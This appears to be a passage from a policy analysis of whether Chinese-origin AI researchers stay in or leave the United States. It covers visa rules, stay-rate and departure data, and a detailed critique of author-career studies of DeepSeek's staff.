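Optional Practical Training has long let foreign students work for a year after graduation, or three years if their degree is in science or engineering. They can change employers if the new job fits their field of study, but they can be unemployed for only a limited time. During this period most try to get an H-1B visa, which an employer has to request. Companies face a yearly cap, with a lottery when demand exceeds it, while universities are exempt. A good researcher can therefore lose the chance to stay at a company through bad luck, and may then take a university post or a job abroad.

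An H-1B worker can move to another American lab if that lab files its own petition. Workers who lose their jobs have had 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave. Rahman reports that the Trump administration has proposed ending this grace period and charging $103,265 for some petitions, after a judge blocked an earlier fee of $100,000. Without the grace period, an engineer who loses her job when a lab cancels her project might have to go back to China before she could arrange another American job, and she would appear in the data the same way as someone who chose to return.

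Some researchers qualify instead for an O-1 visa, which is for people of extraordinary ability and has no lottery. A Chinese doctoral student in Texas told Nikkei Asia that O-1 holders "should be OK", but was not sure what the president would do. Another student, who works on sensors with military uses, was debating whether to seek permanent residence and a job at an American defence company.

Researchers gain the most freedom when they get permanent residence, or a green card. The law limits how many employment-based green cards can go to people born in any one country, so applicants born in China often wait years longer than others. Birthplace normally determines the queue, so someone born in Chengdu who now holds a Canadian passport would still join the Chinese queue, while someone born in Malaysia with a degree from Tsinghua would not. Changing employers during the wait can mean repeating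 part of the application, which gives people a reason to stay in their jobs. Researchers with especially strong records can sometimes apply without an employer.

Researchers with a green card can work for almost any employer and take time off between jobs. They can also visit China with less worry about getting back in, although a long absence can put the card at risk. Most can apply for citizenship after five years. They are freer than H-1B holders to leave an American lab for China, because a short stay there need not prevent them from returning to the US, but they are also under less pressure to go.

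Immigration status can also determine what people may work on. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to limit its most powerful models to US nationals, according to *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026). The order covered the company's own employees, many of them foreign nationals. Rumours spread that it had shut out Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher there, but his green card made him a "US person" and therefore exempt, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*. A colleague on an H-1B visa would not have been exempt. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) reports that the White House had lifted the ban by 1 July.

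### What American labs would lose

Several of these researchers have held senior posts. Shengjia Zhao, who did his first degree at Tsinghua, is one of four researchers Meta hired from OpenAI in June 2025. Meta promoted him to chief scientist of its superintelligence group the following month, according to *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (Wagner, 2025). Another of the four, Jiahui Yu, had led OpenAI's Perception team, according to Fortune (2025). At xAI, Wu led the reasoning team. About a fifth of all staff on the leaked Meta list were at level eight or above, a senior grade, but the published summary does not give the share of those senior staff who were Chinese.

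OpenAI's chief research officer told staff that Meta's hiring felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something", though these researchers were moving between two American companies. Meta has reportedly offered as much as $300 million over four years to keep top researchers, so executives clearly believe that a few individuals matter greatly. Such offers are a poor guide to the value of an average engineer, and Meta may be paying partly to keep those people away from its competitors.

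The effect of losing a whole group is harder to estimate. If every GPT-5 contributor with a Chinese degree had left, OpenAI would have lost about 72 people, some much easier to replace than others. The departures at xAI offer only a loose comparison. As its last founders left, Musk said the company was being "rebuilt from the foundations up", but he also said it had not been built right the first time. The departures may therefore have been a result of its problems as much as a cause.

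Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the June order would convince many Chinese-born researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI to return to China (Fortune, 2026). The ban ended within three weeks, so it was a weak test of his prediction. *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic named immigration policy as a business risk when it filed to go public that October. Companies list many unlikely risks in such filings, and Anthropic's warning covered skilled workers from every country.

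A lab that lost its Chinese-origin staff would struggle to replace them, because roughly two-fifths of US-based researchers in the conference data are of Chinese origin. Its rivals could hire the people it drove away, but if national policy drove them away, every American lab would have to compete for the remaining three-fifths, and Chinese companies would have a larger pool of experienced people to recruit from.

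## Measuring who stays and who returns

Analysts have three ways to measure how many Chinese-origin researchers leave the United States. They can pick a group of researchers and look them up years later, which gives a stay rate. They can count how many leave each year, usually by searching publication records for people whose address changes from an American institution to a Chinese one. Or they can ask researchers whether they plan to stay or leave.

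A stay rate comes closest to measuring what an American lab needs to know, which is how likely a given colleague is to leave. But it takes years to collect and covers people who entered the field some time ago. A yearly count of departures shows changes sooner, but it can't show how likely people are to leave unless the size of the group is also known. Departures can triple simply because three times as many people are in the country. People's plans to stay or leave change earliest, but many never carry them out.

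### The 100 researchers of 2019

MacroPolo's 2019 sample contained 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions. In 2025 Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where each of them worked and found 87 still at US institutions, ten at Chinese companies or universities, and three at institutions in other countries.

Forty-one of the 87 worked for American companies, more than half of them at seven of the largest technology firms, including Google, Meta and Nvidia. Another 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. Many had moved from a university to a company in the meantime, so American companies gained people from this group while a few others left for China.

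Of the ten who went to China, five became professors at leading universities, two founded start-ups (one was Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI) and two took senior posts at large technology companies. Sheehan and Zhuang don't describe the tenth. So only four or five of the original 100 took their experience directly into Chinese companies in six years.

Because these 100 people represent a larger population, the share going to China could reasonably be anywhere from about 5 to 17 per cent (the 95 per cent interval). If the rate was constant over the six years, ten departures in 100 mean that about 1.7 per cent of those remaining left each year, with a range of roughly 0.9 to 3.1 per cent.

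The even spread is only an assumption. Travel restrictions made returning difficult from early 2020 until China reopened its borders in 2023, and flights remained scarce afterwards. If all ten had left in the last two years, the current rate would be about 5 per cent a year. Yang returned in 2023, but Sheehan and Zhuang give no dates for the others.

They also sorted people by their institution's home country rather than by where they worked, so someone who moved to an American company's Beijing lab would count as staying, and someone who moved to a Chinese company's California office would count as leaving.

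The 2019 group may be a poor guide to whether researchers hired since then will stay. Its members had papers at a leading conference three years before ChatGPT appeared, and they have had six years to get green cards, win tenure and raise children in America. Someone who joined OpenAI from a doctoral programme in 2024 has had less time to settle and has more Chinese employers to choose from.

### Stay rates of Chinese doctoral graduates

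The federal figures cover far more people, in every science. *Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas Remain* (NCSES, 2025) counts 15,800 Chinese citizens on temporary visas who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019. In 2023, about 13,150 of them lived in the United States, a stay rate of 83 per cent, and 2,700 lived elsewhere. The second group includes people in Canada or Singapore, so less than 17 per cent of the total lived in China.

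The recent trend is unclear. In an earlier NCSES table, the five-year rate was 88 per cent for the graduates of 2015 to 2017, so it has since dropped by five points. But the ten-year rate rose from 81 per cent for the graduates of 2010 to 2012 to 85 per cent for those of 2012 to 2014. Both rates come from a sample survey, so small differences between editions can be noise. For computing and mathematics graduates of all nationalities, the ten-year rate rose from 63 to 76 per cent between the same two tables, though a change in how the agency classifies fields may explain part of the rise.

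Even the longer decline, from over 90 per cent for the graduates of the early 2000s, is not certain. NCSES warns in *Stay rates for U.S. S&E doctoral degree recipients with temporary visas* that its estimates before 2011 may not be comparable with later ones because the source data changed.

The five-year and ten-year stay rates cover different groups of graduates, but if the groups behaved alike, nearly everyone who left did so within five years of the doctorate. Losing 17 per cent in five years works out at about 3.7 per cent a year, and losing 15 per cent in ten years at 1.6 per cent. A lab staffed mostly by recent graduates should therefore lose people faster than the 1.7 per cent a year in Carnegie's older group. NCSES gives no separate rate for Chinese graduates in computing. The five-year stay rate for computing and mathematics graduates of all nationalities is 75 per cent, close to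 the 73 per cent for all fields together.

### Counting departures across the sciences

Returns to China have risen steeply. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) used the addresses on more than 2.3 million papers to track scholars' moves and compared each year's returns with the 2005 to 2010 level. By 2018, returns were four to five times that level among junior scholars and three to four times among scholars with at least 25 publications. By 2021, they were five to six times that level in most fields. The study combines engineering and computer science in one of its three groups, so its figures include AI but don't measure it separately.

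The published version of the study gives absolute numbers. Kim reports in *Coming Home* that the number of scientists of Chinese descent leaving the United States rose from about 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the share going to China rose from 48 to 67 per cent. Moves to China therefore grew about fourfold, from roughly 430 a year to 1,760. Brookings, also using publication records, gives a lower figure for 2021 of a little over 1,400.

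Other databases give very different totals.

| Who is counted | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists of Chinese descent leaving the US for any country | about 900 (2010) | 2,621 (2021) |
| The same, going to China | about 430 (2010) | about 1,760 (2021) |
| Authors who first published in China, moved to the US and went back | about half the later figure (2010) | over 4,500 (2017) |
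| Ethnically Chinese authors in elite natural science journals, moving to China from any country | 31 (2004) | 1,409 (2022) |

The figure of 4,500 comes from a study of Elsevier's journal database that Physics World reported. In that study, only about 1.4 scientists stayed in America for every one who returned, which implies that about 42 per cent went back. The rule for inclusion probably explains the difference from NCSES's 17 per cent. The study includes a scientist at a Chinese university who spends a year visiting Michigan, but not someone who goes to Michigan for a doctorate and publishes her first paper there, even though she is much closer to the typical employee of an American AI lab.

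The bottom row comes from the working paper behind the SCCEI brief, which covers chemistry, physics and the life sciences but not AI. More than half of the returnees in the paper came from the United States. The paper also found that better-cited scientists had become more likely to return than less-cited ones, by about three percentage points between 2003 and 2022. Chemists account for almost all of that shift, so it is weak evidence that America is losing its best AI researchers in particular.

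Recent counts are mostly lists of individual moves. Kim reports that at least 85 scientists and engineers left American jobs for full-time posts at Chinese research institutions between early 2024 and late 2025, more than half of them in 2025. A list of known moves will miss most junior people, so the low total does not mean that departures have collapsed since 2021. Kim's table is misleading because it places a similar list, of 50 tenure-track scholars in the first half of 2025, below the database counts for earlier years, as though the two were comparable.

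### What students say they will do

NCSES also asks new doctoral graduates whether they intend to stay in the United States. Among Chinese citizens on temporary visas, 79.4 per cent said yes in 2018, 73.8 per cent in 2021 and 79.3 per cent in 2024, according to *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay*. The dip came during the pandemic. The answers have been a fair guide to what graduates later do. About 79 per cent of the graduates of 2018 and 2019 planned to stay, and 83 per cent of the 2017 to 2019 graduates were in the country in 2023. The 2024 answers predate the second Trump administration.

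Another survey seems to show a much larger shift. Himelfarb, Esipova and colleagues surveyed 1,252 students, four-fifths of them working towards doctorates, for *Study of Chinese Graduate Students in the United States* (2024). Almost equal shares planned to stay and to return. Among men, 40 per cent planned to stay and 43 per cent to return, while among women 48 per cent planned to stay and 33 per cent to return.

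Kim calls this even split a striking reversal from an earlier "87 percent stay rate", but the comparison is unsound because the two figures come from different questions. The 87 per cent, as Kim explains earlier in the article, is the share of doctoral graduates who intended to stay, and on NCSES's version of that question the figure was still 79 per cent in 2024. Himelfarb and colleagues asked about eventual plans, and many of their respondents meant to work in America before returning. Two-thirds of those planning to return intended to apply for Optional Practical Training first, and 24 per cent hoped for an H-1B visa, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *Amid Declining U.S. Enrollment, Many Chinese Students Cite Negative Experiences*. A student who plans to work in America before returning could truthfully tell NCSES that she intends to stay and tell Himelfarb's team that she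 intends to return.

The sample is also less random than its stated three-point margin of error implies. The researchers wrote software to collect Chinese-looking names from university websites, then recruited more people through WeChat, Telegram and Facebook. Three-quarters of the respondents were men, and a sample with more women would have leaned further towards staying.

If people do follow these plans, the two surveys together describe a career path that matters for the transfer of know-how, in which a student earns a doctorate, works for an American company for three to six years and then moves to China. Someone who left after six years would still count as a stayer in NCSES's five-year figures, despite taking home much more practical experience than a new graduate. The ten-year rate of 85 per cent suggests that such careers were uncommon among people who graduated in 2012 to 2014,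 but it can't show whether they still are.

### The headhunters' figures

The Financial Times reported in April 2026 that three headhunters had moved more than 30 US-based AI researchers to China in a year, compared with low single digits the year before. If the earlier number was three, this was a tenfold rise. Such a rise is compatible with a group in which 87 per cent stayed, because the researchers who moved were a small share of those who could have.

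By the estimate built from Carnegie's shares, about 3,700 Chinese-origin authors at NeurIPS 2025 worked in America. If they kept moving to China at 1.7 per cent a year, about 65 would go annually. The headhunters' 30 is less than half of that. Their business could have grown tenfold without any rise in total departures if Chinese companies began paying agents to find people they used to approach through friends and former classmates.

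If the 27 or so additional moves instead all came on top of the usual 65, the yearly rate would rise to about 2.5 per cent. After six years at that rate, 86 per cent of the group would not have gone to China, compared with 90 per cent in Carnegie's follow-up.

The result is very different if these three headhunters arranged only one in five of the additional moves. About 200 people a year, or 5.4 per cent of the group, would now be leaving for China, and more than a quarter would go within six years. The importance of the report therefore depends on the three headhunters' share of the market, for which there is no public figure.

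The rate is also probably higher among the people Chinese companies want most, because the 3,700 include many students. If 1,000 of them are experienced company researchers and all 30 recruits were among those, headhunters alone moved 3 per cent of that group in a year. Returns from American companies have probably risen since 2024, from a low level, but most Chinese-origin researchers still appear to stay.

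The Economist's finding that 28 per cent of Chinese-origin authors with foreign graduate degrees were working in China in 2025 covers a different group from Carnegie's follow-up, which helps explain why the two look harder to reconcile. It counts degrees from all foreign countries and includes people who went home straight after graduating and never joined the American workforce. It also leaves out Chinese-origin staff at American labs who no longer publish, which makes the returning share look larger.

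### Returning and never leaving

China is keeping more of its own graduates, and the increase comes largely from people who never went abroad. More than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's main papers, for example, never left China to study or work, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI’s Talent Base* (2025). Researchers who have never worked in an American lab can't bring its unpublished methods back to China.

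The number of Chinese students enrolled in America fell by about a quarter, from a peak of 373,000 in 2019–20 to 277,000 four years later, according to the Migration Policy Institute. The institute also reports that the United States refused 36 per cent of Chinese student visa applications in 2023, then a record. The Economist reports that in 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' links to institutions in China.

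This decline has not yet reduced the number of new doctorates. Chinese citizens on temporary visas earned 6,188 American research doctorates in 2018 and 6,756 in 2024. A doctorate often takes five or six years, so most of the 2024 graduates arrived before the pandemic. The enrolment totals also include undergraduates and master's students, so the number starting doctorates may have fallen less. If it has fallen, American labs will have fewer Chinese graduates to hire towards the end of this decade.

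Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) that this shrinking supply may eventually matter more than the departures. That seems right for American research capacity, since most earlier students stayed and worked in the US for decades, and a student who never arrives contributes none of that work. Fewer arrivals now also mean fewer people who could later take know-how from American labs to China, although China keeps the talent itself.

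### Why people return

Nobody has surveyed a representative group of AI researchers who went back to China. The evidence on why they returned comes from students who have not yet left, academics in other sciences, a few interviews and the timing of departures.

Family has the clearest support among the stated reasons for returning. In Himelfarb and colleagues' survey, 41 per cent of the students planning to return gave family reunification as a reason, ahead of economic prospects in China (23 per cent) and discrimination in America (21 per cent). Very few mentioned government talent programmes. Kim connects the family motive to China's one-child policy, which left many people now in their thirties and forties as the only support for two ageing parents. This is plausible, but it would raise returns gradually as parents grow old, so it could not explain a tenfold jump in one year. It is also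 hard to test with the survey, because 81 per cent of respondents were only children, and the only children had lower household incomes and attended lower-ranked universities than the rest.

The timing of returns fits well with the idea that better work in China draws people back. Returns rose through the 2010s as Chinese research budgets grew, and the headhunters' business grew rapidly after Chinese companies began releasing models close to the best American ones. Most of the returnees in Carnegie's group became professors, founders or executives, posts that offer independence or authority. Lee says many Chinese scientists face a barrier to promotion in American workplaces, a "bamboo ceiling", which would make such posts more attractive. Early-career returnees told The Economist that a strong job market, interesting opportunities and closeness to family outweighed the drawbacks. Some of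 them still thought America had the stronger research environment, and some complained of long hours and fierce competition in China. In interviews, people who have already moved may describe the decision more favourably than they felt about it at the time.

Suspicion of Chinese scientists probably added to departures after 2018, but it can't have started the rise. Xie and colleagues show that returns climbed steadily for years before the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, and faster afterwards. Kim puts the acceleration at 75 per cent. In the life sciences, returns by experienced scholars rose after 2019 while returns by junior ones slowed. This points to a real effect, because many of the Initiative's cases concerned undisclosed Chinese links on federal grant applications, especially in medical research, and experienced scientists are more likely to hold such grants.

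In the student survey, those who reported discrimination on campus were 4.6 times more likely to plan to return. This may overstate the effect of discrimination, because students who already feel out of place and mean to leave may notice or remember more slights. Suspicion can also lead people to move to another American employer, as it did the Yao Shunyu who left Anthropic for Google. Fear is a poor predictor of departure. Xie and colleagues found that 61 per cent of the Chinese-origin academics they surveyed had thought of leaving the country, but they describe the number who have returned to China as very small relative to the whole group.

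Visas matter most early in a career. The China Data Lab surveyed former Chinese students and found that many more undergraduates and slightly more graduate students were trying and failing to find jobs that would let them stay. Every data set counts these people as returnees, though they wanted to stay. Visa trouble explains much less about why a professor or senior engineer with a green card returns. China's new K visa lets science and technology professionals work there without a sponsor. It might help Chinese-born researchers who have become American citizens, but it makes no difference to Chinese nationals, who don't need a visa to return.

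Pay has the weakest support as a general explanation. Pay packages in Silicon Valley are often two or three times those at China's big technology companies, according to Times Higher Education, although Lee says Chinese offers are becoming more comparable. The Qiming Plan, a Chinese government talent programme, offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), plus research grants and help with housing. That could tempt a postdoctoral researcher but would be a large pay cut for an engineer at OpenAI. Shares may be more persuasive than salaries. Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip companies are giving engineers shares to keep them from leaving, and a founder can own much more. Moonshot has raised over a billion dollars since Yang started it, but only two of the ten people in Carnegie's group who went to China founded a company.

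## Checking the staff records of one Chinese lab: DeepSeek

Another way to look for know-how from America is to start with a successful Chinese lab and trace its staff's careers back. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that began in 2023 with money from a hedge fund, suits this method because its papers credit even data annotators and compliance staff. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. If returnees from American labs built R1, they should appear in the company's author lists.

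### Two studies of the author lists

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, used OpenAlex, a free database that groups papers by researcher, to trace the careers of the 223 people credited on five DeepSeek papers. They relied on the institutions listed on each person's papers and found at least one institution for 201 people. Of the 201, 111 had listed only Chinese institutions and 49 had listed an American one at some point. Of those 49, 31 had an American affiliation for a single year, nine for two to four years and nine for five years or more.

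In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, published an update by the same authors, which added the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models. They call the 31 people who appear on every paper the "Key Team".

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known careers | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
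| Any US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Key Team members only ever at Chinese institutions | 14 of 28 | 10 of 31 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Zegart and Johnston's two main conclusions are that China can now produce leading AI researchers without foreign help, and that most of the DeepSeek researchers who trained in America took what they learned back to China in a "one-way knowledge transfer". The evidence for the first conclusion is much stronger.

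### A sample of people who worked for a Chinese company

These studies cover only people who helped write a paper for a Chinese company, so almost all of those who had once worked in America must have come back. The studies therefore can't measure what share of Chinese researchers stay in America. Suppose 1,000 Chinese students finish doctorates in the United States. If 900 stay and 100 go home, perhaps ten of the 100 join DeepSeek. If only 500 stay, perhaps fifty of the other 500 join. In both cases, a study of DeepSeek's authors alone would find that everyone with an American doctorate returned. The Carnegie follow-up, in which 87 of 100 researchers stayed, can measure the share who stay because it started with people in America.

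The update reports that 70.3 per cent of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China. That share is surprisingly low for a Chinese company's papers. The rest must be people who later left DeepSeek, outside collaborators, or mistakes in the database.

Some of the records are clearly wrong. The 2025 study lists 15 authors with a current American affiliation, at places that include Boston Children's Hospital and Health First, a healthcare company in Florida. It classes Peiyi Wang as someone who moved to the United States and stayed, although DeepSeek had just named Wang as a core contributor to R1. Four authors appear never to have studied, trained or worked in China, even though they had written papers for DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou.

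Selection also undermines the update's finding that how long a researcher had spent in America did not predict whether they stayed. Spending longer there might make people much less likely to leave, but those who had been there a long time and never left would not be in the sample.

### Strangers with the same name

According to OpenAlex's *Disambiguation*, its software identifies papers by the same person by comparing names, co-authors, institutions, topics and citations. It also uses ORCID, an identifier that researchers can register for, when a paper includes one. The software can split one person's papers among several profiles or merge several people's papers into one profile. Merging is more likely when Chinese names are printed in the Latin alphabet, as with the two researchers called Yao Shunyu.

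Merging an author's profile with that of a stranger who worked in America gives the author an American career they never had. This raises the number of authors with US ties and lowers the number who appear to have trained only in China. Splitting one person's papers between two profiles can have the opposite effect, because the analyst may never find the profile that holds the American papers.

The appendix to the 2025 study shows signs of many merged records. At least ten of the 65 American institutions it lists are hospitals, healthcare companies or drug makers, including Pfizer. It also lists FuelCell Energy, Creative Commons and ORCID itself. A few of the medical links may be real, since AI researchers sometimes work with hospitals. But OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* reports that false links to institutions are especially common for companies and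 small institutes, and that these errors also affect security screening.

*Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?*, an article in the higher-education newsletter College Towns, provides a separate check. It draws on personal websites, LinkedIn and other public profiles to describe the education of DeepSeek's main contributors. The table compares this information and a few other biographies with careers in the 2025 study.

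| Author | Career in the 2025 study | Career in biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, founder | Repeated moves between China and the US | Two degrees from Zhejiang University, no study abroad |
| Zhenda Xie | Eight years at UCLA and Optica | University of Science and Technology of China, then a Tsinghua doctorate |
| Peiyi Wang | Boston College, stayed in the US | Tianjin University, then a Peking University doctorate |
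| Zhihong Shao | University of Michigan | Beihang University, then a Tsinghua doctorate |
| Qihao Zhu | Carnegie Mellon and Singapore | Peking University doctorate |
| Daya Guo | Rensselaer Polytechnic and Microsoft Research in Britain | Two degrees from Sun Yat-sen University, the doctorate joint with Microsoft's Beijing lab |
| Ruoyu Zhang | Began in the US | Two degrees from Peking University |
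| Zhiyu Wu | Repeated moves between China and the US | Two degrees from Peking University |
| Junxiao Song | South Korea | Zhejiang University, then a doctorate in Hong Kong |

Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Shanghai magazine, confirms that Liang never studied abroad, and Tech Buzz China's *SHAO Zhihong (邵智宏)* (2026) lists the same two universities for Shao. *Junxiao Song*, a page on Song's doctoral adviser's website, confirms his degree from Hong Kong. The eight years in the United States recorded for Xie may belong to an optics researcher with the same name, since Optica is an optics society. Other databases also combine the records of people with the same name. *Zhihong Shao*, a profile on a computer science website, lists DeepSeek's mathematics papers alongside a study of chest pain in heart patients.

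None of the eight supposed American careers in the table appears in the biographies. If the biographies are complete, reclassifying those eight people raises the number who trained only in China from 111 to 119, or 59 per cent, and cuts the number with US ties from 49 to 41, or 20 per cent. The eight are not a random sample, because the study named people partly for their striking careers, and striking careers are more likely to be errors. A biography could also omit a short visit to an American university. The error rate among all 49 is therefore unknown, but it is high enough that the study's career histories are unsafe to use for any individual.

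The study lists nine authors as having spent at least five years in America. One is Minghua Zhang, listed with more than a decade at Stony Brook and the State University of New York. Stony Brook University's *Minghua Zhang* describes a climate scientist who arrived there in 1988 and became dean of its marine and atmospheric school. Stony Brook University (2011) announced the appointment. The dean is almost certainly not the Minghua Zhang on DeepSeek's first paper. He began his career at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so confusing the two men may also have inflated the study's count of 53 authors with links to the academy or its institutes. Another of the nine is listed only as "B. Zhang", which is not enough to identify anyone.

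Many people on the author lists were not researchers. DeepSeek's V3 paper credited 30 data annotators and 17 business and compliance staff. Only 22 of the 223 authors had no known career in OpenAlex, so at least 25 of these 47 people must have had one. Some may have research degrees. But if OpenAlex shows a career for a compliance officer who has never published elsewhere, that career belongs to someone else.

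### How often OpenAlex gets Chinese names wrong

Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, assembled verified lists of papers for 900 scholars in China and compared them with OpenAlex. Of these scholars, 87 had more than one OpenAlex profile and 72 had none, compared with 54 and 108 of 900 American scholars. OpenAlex contained papers by 851 of the Chinese scholars, but only 657 had a profile that included any of their papers. For every region they tested, they describe precision, the share of papers in a profile that belong to that person, as "not high". Their Chinese sample included more people with several email addresses, who are harder to match, so it may exaggerate the difference between the countries.

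Other tests give better results for OpenAlex. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) cites an earlier benchmark in which OpenAlex had an F1 score of about 0.82, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision with the share of a person's papers that the profile captures. The paper's own check of 100 authors found that 96 had the right papers. But those authors had published at leading machine-learning conferences between 2003 and 2012, when Chinese researchers were less common there, so the result probably overstates OpenAlex's accuracy for DeepSeek's staff. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), by contrast, found a profile for one Xiaohong Chen with 19,030 publications, or about one a day for 52 years.

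Zegart and Johnston collected their data in February 2025, and the timing may have made matters worse. Priem (2024), in *recent bugs in name disambiguation*, told OpenAlex users in October 2024 that new ORCID data had introduced errors into author matching, and that he expected a fix in January. Augustyn (2026), in *Significant errors in author information*, reported in May 2026 that OpenAlex had apparently merged a researcher called Miaosen Pang with someone in biomedicine.

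### Degrees and people missing from the database

Careers reconstructed from papers miss any time abroad that produced no publication. A DeepSeek engineer who took a master's degree in Pittsburgh and published nothing there would seem to have trained entirely in China, as would one who spent three years at an American company that kept its work secret. These gaps make the American share look too small. The study's list of US institutions omits Nvidia, for example, although College Towns found that the DeepSeek researcher Zizheng Pan had apparently interned there.

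The choice of papers may have had a similar effect. Zegart and Johnston describe the five papers they studied as DeepSeek's entire public research output, but the company had released others. One, on its VL2 model, lists among its authors Xingchao Liu, who has a doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin.

Missing career data probably biases the result the other way. Ten of the people missing from the 2025 study had profiles averaging 4.4 papers, which suggests that they were junior. Xinmin Weekly reports that most of DeepSeek's staff are recent graduates or doctoral interns from leading universities, and that nearly all of them studied and gained their experience in China. The missing people are therefore more likely than the others to have trained in China. The update lacks career data for 85 of its 356 authors. The China-only share would be 41 per cent if none of them trained only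 in China and 65 per cent if all of them did, and the true share is probably closer to 65 per cent.

### Citations as a measure of experience

Zegart and Johnston also dispute the common story that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced staff. Their evidence is the DeepSeek authors' citation counts, which had a mean of 1,059 and a median of 249. A few heavily cited people can raise the mean a lot, and so can a data error. If OpenAlex merged one author's profile with that of a stranger who had 50,000 citations, the mean for the 211 authors with profiles would rise by about 237, while the median would hardly change.

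The median is therefore the better guide, and it supports the claim only weakly. The 265 authors listed for OpenAI's o1 had a median of 338, higher than DeepSeek's 249. DeepSeek's Key Team had a median of 501, but comparing a core group with OpenAI's full list favours DeepSeek. A fair test would compare the Key Team with OpenAI's most central contributors.

Citations can also reflect a model's success more than its builders' earlier experience, because everyone credited on a popular DeepSeek paper gets all of its citations. According to the update, this helped raise the median for the whole group to 681. The update also gives the Key Team's earlier median as roughly 700, although the 2025 study put it at 501.

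Xinmin Weekly reports that, under an unwritten rule at DeepSeek, applicants with more than eight years' experience have no chance of being hired and those with more than five must be exceptional. A recent doctoral graduate could meet this rule and already have a few hundred citations from several papers, so "young" describes the team better than "untested" or "established".

The 2025 study also finds that authors with US affiliations had more citations than the rest, and treats them as central to DeepSeek's work. Merged profiles could produce this pattern even if nobody had gone to America, because adding another person's papers to a researcher's profile also adds that person's citations and institutions. The nine supposed long-stayers, who include Minghua Zhang, Zhenda Xie and "B. Zhang", average 4,541 citations and account for nearly two-fifths of the US group's total.

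### American experience in the core group of 31

According to the 2025 study, eight Key Team members had US affiliations. The text identifies them as the first six people in the table of careers, plus Jiashi Li and Bingxuan Wang. The biographies of the first six mention no American degree or job. The study places Li at Hoshi University, a pharmacy school in Tokyo, before the University of California, Santa Barbara, which is an unusual path for an AI engineer. It classes Bingxuan Wang as someone who moved to America and stayed there, although Wang's name is on all five papers. If the first six are excluded, at most two members of the Key Team have any American experience, not counting visits that their biographies omit.

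The update reports that ten of the 31 had careers only in China, down from 14 of the 28 with known careers a year earlier. The drop is hard to explain as a real change. Anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five, so if the group stayed at 31, it should contain the same people. Four of them would have had to gain a foreign affiliation while working for DeepSeek. OpenAlex may instead have moved papers between profiles, or the update may have counted names differently, since it used a stricter rule for including authors.

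The Key Team may also leave out important people. dblp, a computer science database, lists "R. X. Xu" and "Y. Wu" on DeepSeek's first paper. They are probably Runxin Xu and Yu Wu, who were core contributors to R1 and earned their degrees in China. Neither is on the list of 31, perhaps because DeepSeek spelled their names differently on later papers. College Towns found the education of 12 of R1's 18 core contributors, and all 12 had studied in China, including one in Hong Kong. Liang has said of the team behind the earlier V2 model that "they are all local". Pride may have led him to overstate this, but these biographies broadly support him.

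Some American influence reached the core group without its members moving to America. Guo did his doctorate jointly with Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, and Xie was an intern there. College Towns also looked at the professors and researchers who had advised DeepSeek's staff. Most had trained in China, but a few had American doctorates, including one from Cornell. American know-how acquired this way can be just as useful, but a count of people who worked in the United States leaves it out.

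The study's list of American institutions may be its most revealing evidence about unpublished methods. Google is the only leading AI developer on it, with one author, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are absent. Researchers at secretive companies publish less, so the list could have missed some. But Xinmin Weekly reports that Liang did not poach engineers from large technology companies overseas. American universities may have taught some of DeepSeek's staff, but there is little sign that former employees of American AI labs built its models.

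### Policy conclusions

In a policy brief published by Stanford HAI, Zegart and Johnston argue that export controls and spending on computing power can't protect America's lead by themselves. They want the country to compete harder for foreign talent and improve science and mathematics teaching in schools. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2025), Zegart and a colleague also called for a national computing system for universities and closer work with allies. The update divides the problem into two parts: America trains researchers who then leave, and China produces leading researchers who never come to America.

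The evidence from DeepSeek supports only the second half of that diagnosis. America may well be losing more of the researchers it trains, but a sample of people who worked for a Chinese company can't show it. Most of DeepSeek's team were never in America, so better visas for foreign graduates would not have kept them there. The newsletter College Towns interprets the company's success as a sign that Chinese universities have caught up, with returnees playing little part. It quotes Melanie Hart of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, who wants America to recruit DeepSeek's best engineers. The newsletter's author expects that to be difficult because those engineers can now earn competitive salaries in China.

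Closer counterintelligence monitoring of Chinese-born staff at American labs would probably have done little to slow DeepSeek, since so few of its people seem to have worked at one. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models, which would not require a returnee either. But DeepSeek is a poor guide to other Chinese companies, because its hiring rule screens out most of the experienced people who could bring know-how from an American lab.

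## Following returnees who lead Chinese AI teams

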